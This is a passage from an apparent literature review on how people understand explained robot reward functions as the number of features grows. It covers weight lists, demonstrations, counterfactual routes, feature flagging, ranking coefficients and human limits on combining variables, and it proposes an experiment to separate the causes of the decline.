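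A demonstration counted as more informative if it left a smaller range of reward weights possible. In the first study, some people saw demonstrations that became steadily more informative, as a teacher might move from easy exercises to hard ones. This order made little difference overall, but on the hardest tests people did significantly better without it. Participants also rated the most informative demonstrations as the least informative, which suggests that they missed much of the information in them.

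The 2022 paper on counterfactuals treats a demonstration as informative only if it differs from what the person expects. The teaching program simulates people with different beliefs about the weights, works out what each would expect the robot to do, and picks a demonstration that differs from those expectations. The paper also proposes starting with demonstrations that convey information about only some of the features, so that people can learn a long reward function a few weights at a time. Lee reports that people taught with the counterfactual method did better on difficult tests than those taught with the simpler build-up method, but worse on easy ones. Across the studies, better learning sometimes came with more mental effort.

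The last design in the series added tests during the lesson. Lee analyzed data from 204 people who learned two tasks, the delivery task and one with a skateboard that the robot could ride to save effort. Each task had three features, which the researchers named for participants before the lesson. One group only watched demonstrations. A second group also took tests and got feedback. A third group also received extra demonstrations and tests after a mistake, until they answered correctly. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for all groups, 11 for the delivery task and 22 for the skateboard task.

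Participants then predicted the robot's route on six new grids for each task. The group with extra help lost an average of 0.24 units of reward compared with the best route, and the group that saw only demonstrations lost 0.42 (p = 0.027). Most of the gain came from the skateboard task. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they found the exact best route, or in how well they thought they understood the robot.

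Lee also asked people to guess the weights and checked only whether the signs were right. Across both tasks, 218 of 402 answers were correct. There was about one answer per person per task, so an answer probably counted as correct only if all three signs were right, which would happen one time in eight by guessing. People had learned something, but after as many as 22 demonstrations and tests, nearly half the answers were wrong about whether the robot sought or avoided at least one feature. A bar chart of three weights shows the signs at a glance. Lee concludes that people probably don't infer weights the way the algorithm does, and that the harder task may have pushed them toward imitating the robot.

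Both tasks had three features, but people lost an average of 0.18 units of reward on the delivery task and 0.45 on the skateboard task. Lee's team designed the skateboard task to be harder, because whether the skateboard is worth fetching depends on both how far away it is and how far the goal is from the skateboard. A study of feature count would have to hold this kind of difficulty constant.

### Examples against stated weights

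Lee notes that in Sanneman and Shah's 2022 experiments, people who saw the weights directly did better and rated the explanation more highly than people who saw clips picked by HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's method for finding important states. But a state can be important by this measure and still reveal little about how two particular features compare, so one could fairly argue that the experiments compared the weights with a weak version of example behaviors.

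Lee set up a stronger comparison, in which people got a bar graph of the weights, the full program of demonstrations and tests, or both. But it used the same two tasks with three features each, and a list of weights is easiest to read when it is that short. The design therefore can't show which format still works well as features are added.

*Machine Teaching of Collaborative Policies for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found an advantage for examples in a pilot study. A person and a robot cleared toy ducks and Lego bricks from a simulated table, and the reward for an item depended on who picked it up. Some participants watched easy, medium or hard demonstrations, while others got a sheet of the reward values that they could consult as they played. The group that saw easy demonstrations played best, and the group with the sheet was worst at identifying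 the team's strategy. Players with the sheet had to work out who should take which item, while those who watched demonstrations were shown. But the pilot had only 12 participants, three per group, so one person could have changed the ranking.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger comparison. They analyzed data from 127 people for a highway game with three reward components and 159 people for Pacman with four. Participants saw either important moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS or moments sampled from the agent's ordinary play. Half of the groups saw these as short videos, and the other half saw still images with reward bars next to them. For each pair of components, participants then said which one the agent valued more, or that it valued both equally.

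The bars improved accuracy in both games. Without bars, important moments worked better than ordinary ones only in Pacman (p = 0.002). Adding important moments to the bars made no significant difference overall, but it may have helped with close calls. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and these are the shares of correct answers about that agent:

| What people saw | Correct answers |
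|---|---|
| Ordinary moments, video | 18% |
| Important moments, video | 26% |
| Ordinary moments with bars | 44% |
| Important moments with bars | 55% |

Guessing among three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so the videos gave people no useful information about this preference and may have misled them. The estimates for the two groups with bars overlap too much to tell which did better. On a similarly close choice in Pacman, every group scored below one third.

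Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their question may have favored the bars. It asked people to compare components, which the bars show. In Pacman, the researchers had also determined each agent's preferences partly from its Q-values, the numbers the bars display. A video might have been more useful to people asked to predict where the agent would go next.

### Telling whether an update helped

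A teacher who has just corrected a robot may only want to know if it has improved. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this in *Assessing Policy Updates*, using a grid game in which an agent collects colored balls and avoids lava. The reward function had five features, and the researchers told participants how many points each was worth. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the program then proposed the pre-trained policy that agreed best with the corrections so far.

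A control group got the new policy automatically, without a demonstration. The others saw the old and new policies side by side and could accept or reject the change. The comparison used the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The analysis covered 280 people.

In the control group, 65 percent of the updates improved the agent's average score across 18 boards, so accepting every update would have been right about two thirds of the time. People who saw the board with the largest difference judged the updates most accurately across the 18 boards. They were especially good at catching harmful updates, making the right choice on 73 percent of them, compared with 42 percent for people who saw the corrected board again. Seeing the corrected board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board, but people who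 saw it tended to miss harm on other boards.

The choice of situation matters. If an update changed the cup robot's weight for closeness to the person from −5 to −4, the change would show up in a side-by-side clip of the robot choosing between the detour and the short cut, but not in one of it choosing between routes A and B.

This use of example behaviors could still work well as features are added, because viewers compare the behavior with their own preferences and don't have to infer any weights. But a single pair of clips can miss a change that matters in other situations, and a larger reward function allows more such changes. Solomon and colleagues also used the true reward function to find the most revealing board, which a robot still learning the reward function couldn't do. The robot could instead look for a board on which the two versions behave most differently, although that difference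 might matter little to the teacher.

### Counterfactual trajectories for learned rewards

When a neural network represents the reward function, there may be no list of weights to show. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, a 2024 workshop paper by Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, proposes showing part of a route next to an alternative from the same starting point, with the average reward for each. If a car gets +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving toward the next lane, the viewer can guess that the reward function penalizes swerving.

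The scores make these examples much more informative than choices alone. In the cup example, someone who knows the features and sees that routes A, B and C score −16, −19 and −23 can solve three equations to find that the weights are exactly −1, −3 and −5. With eight features, they would need eight suitable routes. Few people would solve eight equations, though, and a neural network's reward may not be a weighted sum of features the viewer can name.

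Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on another neural network instead of on people. They trained it on 800 pairs of routes, each described by 46 hand-made features, and checked how well its predictions matched the rewards of new routes. The correlation was at most 0.60. They suggest that the network may have needed more examples, that the features may have left out relevant information, or that the learned reward function was noisy. They studied only one reward function in one environment.

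The network learned most from pairs with very different rewards, and keeping the routes short barely helped. Wehner and colleagues expect short routes to matter more to people, who can draw conclusions about only a few features at once, and they call for a user study. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), a longer account of the work, also uses a model to stand in for people.

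Example behaviors should have their clearest advantage when the features are unnamed, but none of these experiments tests that case. Wehner's network received 46 features that the researchers had defined. Huang and colleagues assumed that viewers already knew which features mattered, Lee's participants learned the features before the lesson, and Septon and colleagues named the components in their questions. A direct test would show people example behaviors from a reward function whose features nobody has described, then ask them to predict what the robot will do in new situations.

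## The case for explaining only the doubtful part, or testing instead

Weight lists, groups and clips are all meant to convey the whole reward function, and each takes more effort to absorb as the number of features grows. Some researchers drop that goal. Someone who already understands most of a task may need to hear about only one feature, and someone who wants to know whether a reward function is right may be able to check it without reading any weights. In principle, the person then does about as much work with twenty features as with three, because a program finds the doubtful feature or does the comparison.

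### Repairing one misunderstanding at a time

In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes describe a robot that estimates what its human partner has misunderstood about a task and explains only that. They assume that the partner plans sensibly from an incomplete reward function, so a bad move suggests that a component is missing. For each combination of components the partner might know, the robot has a model that predicts how a good planner who knew only those components would act. It then looks for the model that best fits the partner's moves.

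The robot then simulates what the partner will do with their current understanding, and repeats the simulation with each missing component added in turn. It chooses the single addition that would earn the most true reward, and speaks up if the benefit outweighs the penalty for interrupting. Suppose someone choosing between the cup robot's routes A, B and C knows only about path length. They pick B, the shortest, which has a true score of −19. If the robot tells them about the laptop, B still looks best. If it tells them about the person, A looks best, and A's true score is −16. The robot would therefore mention only the person.

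Tabrez and colleagues tested the idea with 26 people, who each worked with a robot arm to fill a six-by-six grid with colored blocks. No color could appear twice in the same row or touch itself, even diagonally. When someone picked up a block that would make the puzzle unsolvable, the robot warned them before they placed it. It told some people only that the move would lead to failure, and told others which rule the move would break as well. Six people never made this mistake, so they heard no warning.

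Eight of the ten people who got only a warning still ruined the game, compared with two of the ten who also got a reason. Tabrez and colleagues had not expected this difference. If the reason had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2 percent of the time, according to an exact test. Survey answers suggest that people who got only the warning didn't believe it, because the move looked fine to them. Of the two who failed despite hearing a reason, one had been too absorbed to listen and the other had started to treat the robot as a rival.

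This is good evidence that a short reason makes people act on advice, but weak evidence that it repairs their understanding of a reward function. The researchers had taught everyone both rules beforehand and tested them with practice puzzles. People lacked the ability to see several moves ahead, which the framework assumes they have. The task also had only three reward components (the two rules and winning), so it provides little evidence about longer reward functions.

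Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales badly. Three components require 8 models of the partner, eight require 256 and twenty require more than a million, each with its own plan to compute. The robot must also know the true reward function, so the method doesn't work for a robot that is still learning it. The method treats each component as either known or unknown to the partner, so the robot can't represent a partner who thinks the weight for closeness to the person is −4 when it is −5. It also doesn't handle people who believe in a reward that doesn't exist.

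### Naming the feature the robot is unsure about

When a robot learns from a teacher, the teacher knows what they want, and the robot has to work out which parts it has missed. Merker and colleagues look for those parts by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If a teacher cares about a feature and attends to it, its value should be similar in every demonstration. Suppose four demonstrations with the coffee cup have closeness totals of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the person and 0, 4, 1 and 3 for the laptop. The variances are 0.25 and 3.33, so closeness to the laptop is more likely to be a feature that the teacher neglected or doesn't care about.

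Raw variances aren't comparable between features, because some features naturally vary more than others. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate demonstrators who optimize each feature and others who ignore it, to estimate the variance to expect in each case. The robot scores every possible set of neglected features by how well it explains the observed variances and picks the most probable set. It then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations. It relies on these mainly for the named feature and on the old demonstrations for the rest.

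The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. To limit this number, the researchers have GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, discard features that don't matter for the task. But the doubling may be avoidable. Their formula treats the variances as independent, so if the initial probabilities are independent too, the robot can decide about each feature separately, making twenty decisions for twenty features. This wouldn't work for Tabrez and colleagues, because a partner's plan depends on the whole combination of components the partner knows.

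Merker and colleagues tested the whole method in simulation, with four features that mattered (distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height above the table and how upright the cup was) and, in some runs, four distractors such as distance to an apple. When one feature was neglected, a robot using the method generally recovered the reward function faster than robots that asked about features at random.

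Their study with a real robot arm used the same four features, and each of its 12 participants gave new demonstrations under all three conditions in the table below. The researchers combined these demonstrations with a fixed earlier set and trained a reward function on them. They then measured how much the true reward of the resulting routes changed, as a share of the range between the worst and best routes.

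| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Change in reward | Workload | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current route | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), although it gained only 2 percent of the range. In the other two conditions, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward function slightly worse. Workload and preferences did not differ significantly. Merker and colleagues think workload changed little because people had to push the same arm through the same motion each time. Some of those who preferred the route said it gave them something concrete to fix, though people who saw it often misjudged which feature was the problem.

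Most of the gain seems to have come from the robot's assumption that, once it had named a feature, the new demonstrations were about that feature. When the researchers removed this assumption and weighted all features equally, the change in the naming condition fell to −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, as if the robot had known what people were attending to, the differences were no longer significant. The demonstrations did change, but they also became more varied on the named feature. Some people took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible.

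*Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up paper by the same researchers, asks the teacher to pick the better of two simulated routes, which is less demanding than giving new demonstrations. The robot keeps its estimates for well-taught features, discards those for neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Its questions concentrate on the neglected features, and it can tell the teacher to focus on them.

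The researchers tested this in simulation and with people. Across 20 simulated combinations of scene and neglected features, resetting the estimates improved the recovered reward by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, compared with a standard method for choosing questions. In the user study, 12 people answered questions about the coffee task, which has four features. The flawed demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, and the participants gave none. Resetting the estimates and naming the feature each improved the recovered reward significantly, and doing both worked best.

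Here, naming the feature did reduce workload, from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale (p = 0.002), and people found the questions easier to answer. The difference from the earlier study makes sense if most of the effort of choosing between two routes is mental, since naming the feature leaves a person one difference to consider instead of four to weigh against each other. If so, the saving should grow with the number of features, but neither study can confirm this because both showed people four relevant features.

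### Errors in the features that nobody flagged

Suppose the cup robot has learned a weight of −4 for closeness to the person, where the teacher wants −5, and has also learned too little about the laptop. It reports only that it is unsure about the laptop. The teacher answers carefully, and the robot corrects the laptop's weight but keeps taking the short cut past the person. A full list of weights would at least have shown the teacher the −4. An explanation limited to one feature can't reveal an error in another, and it gives the teacher a reason to stop looking for one.

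Merker and colleagues could reply that their robot checks every relevant feature before it names one. That check helps only with errors that show up as variation. If a teacher passes slightly too close to the person in every demonstration, perhaps because the arm is awkward to push, the variance will be low and the robot will probably treat the feature as well taught. The same could happen with a feature that hardly changes during training because nothing in the room affects it.

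The language model can also remove a feature before the robot checks it. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect trouble from ignoring it, and to drop it in unclear cases. A teacher with an unusual priority, such as keeping the arm away from a bowl of nuts because of an allergy, might never be asked about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether they matter, but this would not restore a feature that the language model had already removed.

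Neither user study tested what happens when the robot flags the wrong feature, because the researchers always supplied the correct one. In the simulations for *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot sometimes flagged a feature that the demonstrations had taught well. It then discarded a good estimate and performed worse until the answers to its questions had replaced that estimate. Missing a neglected feature could be harder to undo, since the robot keeps a misleading estimate and asks few questions that would correct it. The researchers acknowledge that mistakes in the diagnosis affect the later steps, and they leave updating the diagnosis during questioning to future work.

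Even a correct flag can cause errors on other features. In the study with the real arm, when the robot asked about the person, the spread between participants' average distances from the laptop was more than three times as large as without guidance. Participants were following instructions to focus on just what the robot didn't understand. The robot guards against this by giving the new demonstrations little weight on the other features.

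Questions that name one feature have a related problem. If a teacher looks only at how close the robot comes to the person, the robot learns that the teacher wants more distance, but little about how much longer a path they would accept to get it. In a simulation with one neglected feature, the version that named the feature did best after a few questions and then got worse. As the robot became more certain about the named feature, that feature's weight increased and the others shrank, because the method limits the overall size of the weights. The researchers suggest widening the teacher's attention as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do so. Some participants noticed the problem too. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features.

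### Approving or rejecting explanations

Testing a reward function can catch errors that the robot doesn't suspect. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) lets a person test the robot by questioning it about particular situations. In the paper's example, a self-driving car's training data always shows drivers stopping for pedestrians with dogs. The data fits a reward function that counts only pedestrians, only pedestrians with dogs, pedestrians or dogs, or any object at all, even a plastic bag. Watching the car stop for a woman with two dogs doesn't show which of these it has learned.

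The tester instead asks the car to explain its reward in that situation. The car gives the reward and a score for how much each feature contributed, and the tester approves or rejects the explanation. If the score for dogs is low, the tester can reject it, even though nobody has shown the car a dog on its own. The car then gives an explanation from another reward function that fits the data, and the tester says which of the two is closer to the right reasoning. The program narrows down the candidate reward functions and repeats the process until the tester approves every explanation.

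This directly answers the objection about unflagged features, because each test covers all of the features in a situation. For linear reward functions, though, it brings back the long list. One of the scoring methods uses the gradient, which is how much the reward changes when a feature increases slightly. For R(s) = w · φ(s), the gradient is w in every situation, so the explanation is the full list of weights. With twenty features, approving an explanation means judging twenty numbers, and comparing two means reading forty.

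Mahmud and colleagues calculate that each comparison of two random explanations halves the remaining possible sets of weights on average, so seven comparisons eliminate 99 percent of them at any feature count. But the more weights there are, the less certain each one remains after that 99 percent is eliminated. If the halving continued, narrowing each of three weights to a tenth of its range would take about 10 comparisons, and doing the same for eight weights would take about 27.

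*REVEALE*, an earlier workshop version by the same researchers (2023), reports experiments in five small simulated domains, with no user study. In the dog domain, the gradient explanations led to an average reward of −2.6, the best possible, compared with −6.1 for a method that learned from ranked routes alone. Saliency maps, which drop the sign of each score, led to −13.5 because they showed that dogs mattered but not whether to stop for them. More training data of the same kind didn't solve the problem, because it still never showed a dog alone.

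These results depend on the tester being able to tell good reasoning from bad. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment study gives some reason to doubt this, since people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its bad price prediction. The tester also chooses which situations to ask about. This matters little for a linear reward function, but a neural network can weigh a feature differently in each situation, so the tester may miss a fault in a situation they didn't ask about. *REVEALE* leaves automatic selection of these situations to future work.

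### Comparing rankings

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from Muslimani and colleagues, requires no one to read weights or feature scores, because it only compares a person's ranking of behaviors with the reward function's. Let P be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. Let X₀ be the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking and Y₀ the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is

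σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

It is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a car gets 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe drive and a 10 percent chance of a crash is worth 9 − 5, or 4, so this reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked higher. If a person's ranking matches the reward function's on the other five pairs, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Changing the crash penalty to −100 lowers the gamble's value to −1 and raises the coefficient to 1, and the person who supplied the ranking never has to look at a penalty.

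That person's work depends on the number of behaviors, not the number of features. Four behaviors give 6 pairs to order, and ten give 45. The features still matter, because a ranking tests only the trade-offs that its behaviors involve. If the teacher ranks the cup robot's routes A, B and C, the faulty weight of −4 for closeness to the person gives the same order as the correct −5, and the coefficient is 1. If the teacher also ranks the detour and the short cut from the earlier example, the faulty weight reverses one of the ten pairs and the coefficient falls to 0.8. With more features, covering all the trade-offs takes more behaviors, which brings back some of the work that the ranking was meant to avoid.

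In a user study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions, with and without the coefficient, for a test problem that others had struggled with. With the coefficient, perceived workload was lower by a factor of 1.5, and participants picked reward functions that produced good behavior 41 percent more often. Nine of the 11 preferred having it. The sample is small, and the participants were specialists, so teachers without such training might benefit more or less. The study measured how well people chose, so they could have followed the coefficient without understanding the reward functions any better.

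A low coefficient also doesn't show which weight is wrong. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners tuned reward functions by hand. When they had the coefficient, their functions led to higher success rates and their perceived workload was 30 percent lower, but they still revised their designs 40 times. Someone tuning eight features who sees a score of 0.8 knows that something is off but has to find it by trial and error. Naming the doubtful feature would shorten that search, if the robot could identify it.

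## Where the views part: the cause of the decline, and whether it carries over to larger rewards

The best format for explaining a large reward function depends on why people understand it less well than a small one. If they forget some of the weights, the designer can keep the list on the screen. If they know the weights but can't combine them, seeing the list for longer won't help, and the display should calculate the totals. Sanneman and Shah found the decline in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, but they don't give a cause in the abstract, so supporters of different formats can all cite the finding.

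### Four causes that could produce the same decline

Forgetting is the simplest explanation for the decline. Someone reads eight weights, puts the list away and later plans a route with the five they remember. Their ranking of the features and their predictions should both get worse, and both should improve if they can keep the list in view.

Another reader may know every weight and rank the features correctly but fail to combine the weights, and so predict the wrong route when several light features outweigh a heavy one. Sanneman and colleagues describe a framework that fits this distinction, Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which are perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. A reader who forgets a weight is missing one of the elements, while one who can't combine the weights fails only at projection.

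The explanation itself may also leave out something the reader needs. For a linear reward function, a designer can calculate how much this costs. Put the features on a common scale, and suppose that the differences between two routes are equally likely to point in any direction. A reader who uses the wrong weights then picks the wrong route with a probability of θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the reader's list of weights and the true one. These are the results for the eight-feature cup robot, assuming a reader who makes no mistakes:

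| What the reader goes by | Angle | Correct choices between two routes |
|---|---|---|
| All eight weights | 0° | 100% |
| Three groups of features with similar weights | 8° | 96% |
| Three groups of features with similar meanings | 23° | 87% |
| The three heaviest weights only | 28° | 85% |
| Only the signs, counting all eight features equally | 28° | 85% |

If people who see the groups with similar meanings choose correctly 80 percent of the time, about 13 of the missing 20 points come from the explanation and 7 from the readers. The last row also shows that random pairs of routes are a forgiving test, since someone who knows only which features the robot seeks and which it avoids does as well as someone who knows the three heaviest weights exactly.

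Finally, the scoring effect could lower raw ranking scores at higher feature counts without any change in understanding.

| Cause | What should fall | What should remove the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Ranking and route prediction, once the list is gone | Keeping the list in view |
| Failure to combine | Route prediction, even with the list in view | Showing the total for each route |
| Lost information | Ranking and route prediction with groups, partial lists and clips, but not with a full list | More detail in the explanation |
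| Scoring | Raw ranking scores, even among people who saw no explanation | Comparing each score with guessing |

The evidence so far points mostly to a failure to combine features, although none of the studies was designed to separate the four causes. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment study, people who could see all eight weights made the largest errors in predicting the model's price, even though they had nothing to remember and the list was complete. In the small duck-and-brick pilot by Morris and colleagues, players who could consult a sheet of reward values were worst at identifying the team's strategy. Scoring alone can't explain the decline either, because workload was also higher in Sanneman and Shah's 2022 experiments.

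### Reading interactions and adding up weights

Psychologists have measured how many variables people can relate at once, but the result is easy to misapply to lists of feature weights. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science. Participants looked at bar graphs about everyday topics, a kind of data they were all used to reading, and chose the words that correctly completed a description.

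The descriptions were about statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate. In a three-way interaction, that difference between carrot and chocolate would depend on whether the cakes have icing. A four-way interaction would add another variable, such as how rich the cakes are.

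Larger interactions need more bars, so Halford and colleagues kept the number of bars equal in the main comparisons. They compared two two-way interactions with one three-way interaction, using eight bars in each case, and did the same for three-way and four-way interactions. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way interactions. Their confidence also fell, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account in which participants complain that they "just lost track".

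Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, repeated most of this with 86 college students. The graph and the text stayed on the screen until the student answered, so forgetting can't explain much of the result. Each problem had four possible answers, which puts guessing at 25 percent. Adding up the counts for their two groups of students gives these figures:

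| Problem | Bars | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 72% | 65 seconds |

Doubling the material at the same level of interaction slowed people down but did not make them less accurate, though they had also had more practice by then. Adding one more variable to the relationship did make them less accurate, with the same number of bars on the screen. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so their study supports the drop at four variables but not the collapse at five.

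People may still be able to read a reward function with five features, because a weighted sum breaks into parts. In Halford and colleagues' problems, a person has to consider all the variables together, since no part of the problem has an answer of its own. With a weighted sum, the reader multiplies one weight by one amount, adds the result to a running total and moves on, so they never hold more than about three numbers in mind, however long the list is. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies the same theory to patients' planning, calls this segmentation: people split a complex task into simpler steps and do them one after another. Adding up weights should therefore get slower and more error-prone as features accumulate, with no sudden drop in performance at the fifth.

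People can also reduce the load by chunking, which means recoding several variables as one. *Planning Following Stroke* gives speed as an example. Speed is distance divided by time, but a driver reads it as a single position on a dial. The driver can't tell from the dial how a change in distance or time would affect the speed. Reward-decomposition bars also reduce the load by combining variables, but they don't show how a change in one of those variables would affect the bar.

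Halford and colleagues' limit still matters for readers who don't do the sum. To judge at a glance whether a detour is worth taking, a reader already has to relate four quantities: two weights and two amounts. In *How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005), Halford warns that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves out some variables, and so make the wrong decision. A reader who looks only at the three heaviest weights in the eight-feature list is simplifying the task in this way. If this is the main cause of the decline, mistakes should cluster on the routes that the lighter features decide, whereas slips in arithmetic would be spread more evenly.

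Ranking seems to be much easier than combining. In another of Du and Sun's experiments, 220 students read statements such as "B < G, G > K, B < K" and put the letters in order without taking notes. They averaged 9.66 correct out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four. A viewer who watches clips that each show one feature outranking another must make the same kind of inference. These results are little evidence about eight features, but they support the prediction that people can keep a ranking while losing the ability to use it.

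Choosing a route is harder partly because the routes differ in several ways. *What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?* (2021) tested this kind of difficulty with statements such as "Henry is more organized and less helpful than Brian". Participants made more mistakes when the statements compared two traits instead of one, and when a problem had three statements instead of two. The second trait also increased mistakes more when there were three statements (p = 0.008). By analogy, adding features to the cup robot's reward function might do little harm when the teacher compares two routes and much more when there are five. An experiment that always offers two routes could miss this.

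None of these tasks involved weights. The apartment study did, but its participants could compare their guesses with the model's predictions during practice. A teacher who has just received a list of weights may not have that feedback.

### Writing a reward function one environment at a time

Evidence about combining weights also comes from people who write reward functions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) compares two ways of writing them. In joint design, the usual method, a person looks for one set of weights that makes the robot behave well in every training environment. A change that fixes the robot's behavior in one environment often spoils it in another. In independent design, the person picks a separate set of weights for each environment, and a program works out a common reward function from all of them.

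The program treats each set of weights as evidence. It considers many candidates for the true reward function and asks how well the route produced by the person's weights would score under each one. For a candidate θ, the probability that the person would have chosen the weights w in a given environment is proportional to

exp(β · R(route produced by w; θ))

where β says how skilled the program assumes the person to be. Multiplying these probabilities across the environments, with a correction so that each adds up to 1, shows which candidates fit all the person's choices. The robot then plans with the average of the plausible candidates.

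Ratner and colleagues showed 30 people a grid world with five kinds of terrain and five training environments. Participants saw the route the robot should take and adjusted one slider per weight until the robot took it. Independent design was faster (p = 0.04), and its reward functions lost less reward on 100 new environments (p < 0.01). It also raised the average rating for ease and speed from 2.35 to 5.49. Sixty other people got similar results with a simulated robot arm and four features: distance from a person's head, their torso, a vase and a table. Across both studies, independent design cut the time by 51 percent on average.

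A further test varied how many of the five terrains appeared in each environment. Independent design did better with three or four terrains per environment, and the two methods were about equal with two or five. Ratner and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that the trade-off is trivial with two terrains, and that with all five the person has to weigh every terrain against every other in each environment anyway. The evidence is clearest for ease of use, where the advantage at three and four terrains remained significant after a correction for 28 comparisons. The differences in time and lost reward did not, though comparisons planned in advance supported them.

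The study tested how people write reward functions, so it can't show how well they understand an explained one. The test that varied the terrains kept the total number of features at five, so it didn't test the effect of feature count. The study does offer evidence about the cause of the decline. People could see every weight on its slider, and in the arm study the program displayed the resulting route, so they had nothing to memorize and no sums to do. Joint design was still hard, because one set of weights had to satisfy several environments at once. A teacher checking a robot's weights against several situations has a similar problem, and a display that adds up the totals wouldn't remove it.

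Ratner and colleagues also found that people took longer in environments where only a few reward functions produce the right route. Those environments led to better reward functions, because a correct answer there rules out more of the wrong ones. Lee, Admoni and Simmons found the same tension with demonstrations, where the most informative ones were hard to learn from.

The study suggests an explanation format that nobody appears to have tested with readers, which is to show one situation at a time and list only the features on which the available routes differ. At a fork where the routes differ only in path length and closeness to the person, the reader would see two lines instead of eight. The program can combine a designer's answers by calculation, but a reader would have to combine the separate explanations unaided, and would face the same difficulty later when a situation involves all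 eight features.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

No published experiment on explained rewards appears to have varied the number of features while also letting one group keep the list in view and taking it away from another. Such an experiment could use reward functions with 3, 6, 12 and 20 features, explained with a full weight list, grouped features or example behaviors. Half of the participants would keep the explanation during the test and half would not. If each person saw all four feature counts but only one format, there would be six groups. A seventh group would see the full list along with the total for each route, and an eighth would get no explanation.

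Participants would rank pairs of features by weight and choose between two routes, because participants who guess would be right half the time on both tasks, however many features there are. The researchers would need to include enough pairs of routes where the low-weight features determine which is better, since people can do well on random pairs with only a rough understanding of the reward function.

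Suppose the group with a visible list falls from 95 percent correct choices at three features to 75 percent at twenty, while the group that also sees the totals stays at 95 percent. The decline then comes from difficulty combining the features. If the groups without the list fall much further than those with it, forgetting also contributes. Testing whether the explanation itself loses information requires no extra group, because researchers can calculate the best possible score for each explanation and compare it with people's scores. When the explanation consists of example behaviors, this calculation requires modeling a perfect viewer, which takes more assumptions.

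If individual changes from one feature count to another have a standard deviation of 0.2, 63 people per group give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two groups' declines. The study's eight groups would then need only about 500 people.

### From a few named features to learned rewards

Even a clear answer about the cause would come from reward functions that a researcher wrote for the study. Sanneman and colleagues justify studying reward functions by noting that robots, recommender systems and large language models all rely on complicated ones. They mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to tune language models with a learned reward. Sanneman discusses possible uses in factories, search and rescue, and planning for the Mars rover Curiosity. But Sanneman and Shah expected weight lists to work best with a short set of interpretable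 features, which these systems may lack.

| Study | Features | Who or what had to use them |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 3 per task | People inferring weights from demonstrations |
| Septon and colleagues | 3 and 4 | People comparing reward components |
| Merker and colleagues | 4 | People giving demonstrations |
| *Asking Smarter Questions* | 4 | People choosing between behaviors |
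| Ratner and colleagues | 4 and 5 | People setting weights |
| Huang and colleagues | 5 | People predicting a car's route |
| Anderson and colleagues | 6 | People predicting an agent's move |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 2 and 8 | People predicting a price |
| Wilde and Alonso-Mora | 3, 4 and 8 | Simulated users |
| Wehner and colleagues | 46 | A neural network standing in for people |
| *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* | Over 60,000 | A language model writing descriptions |

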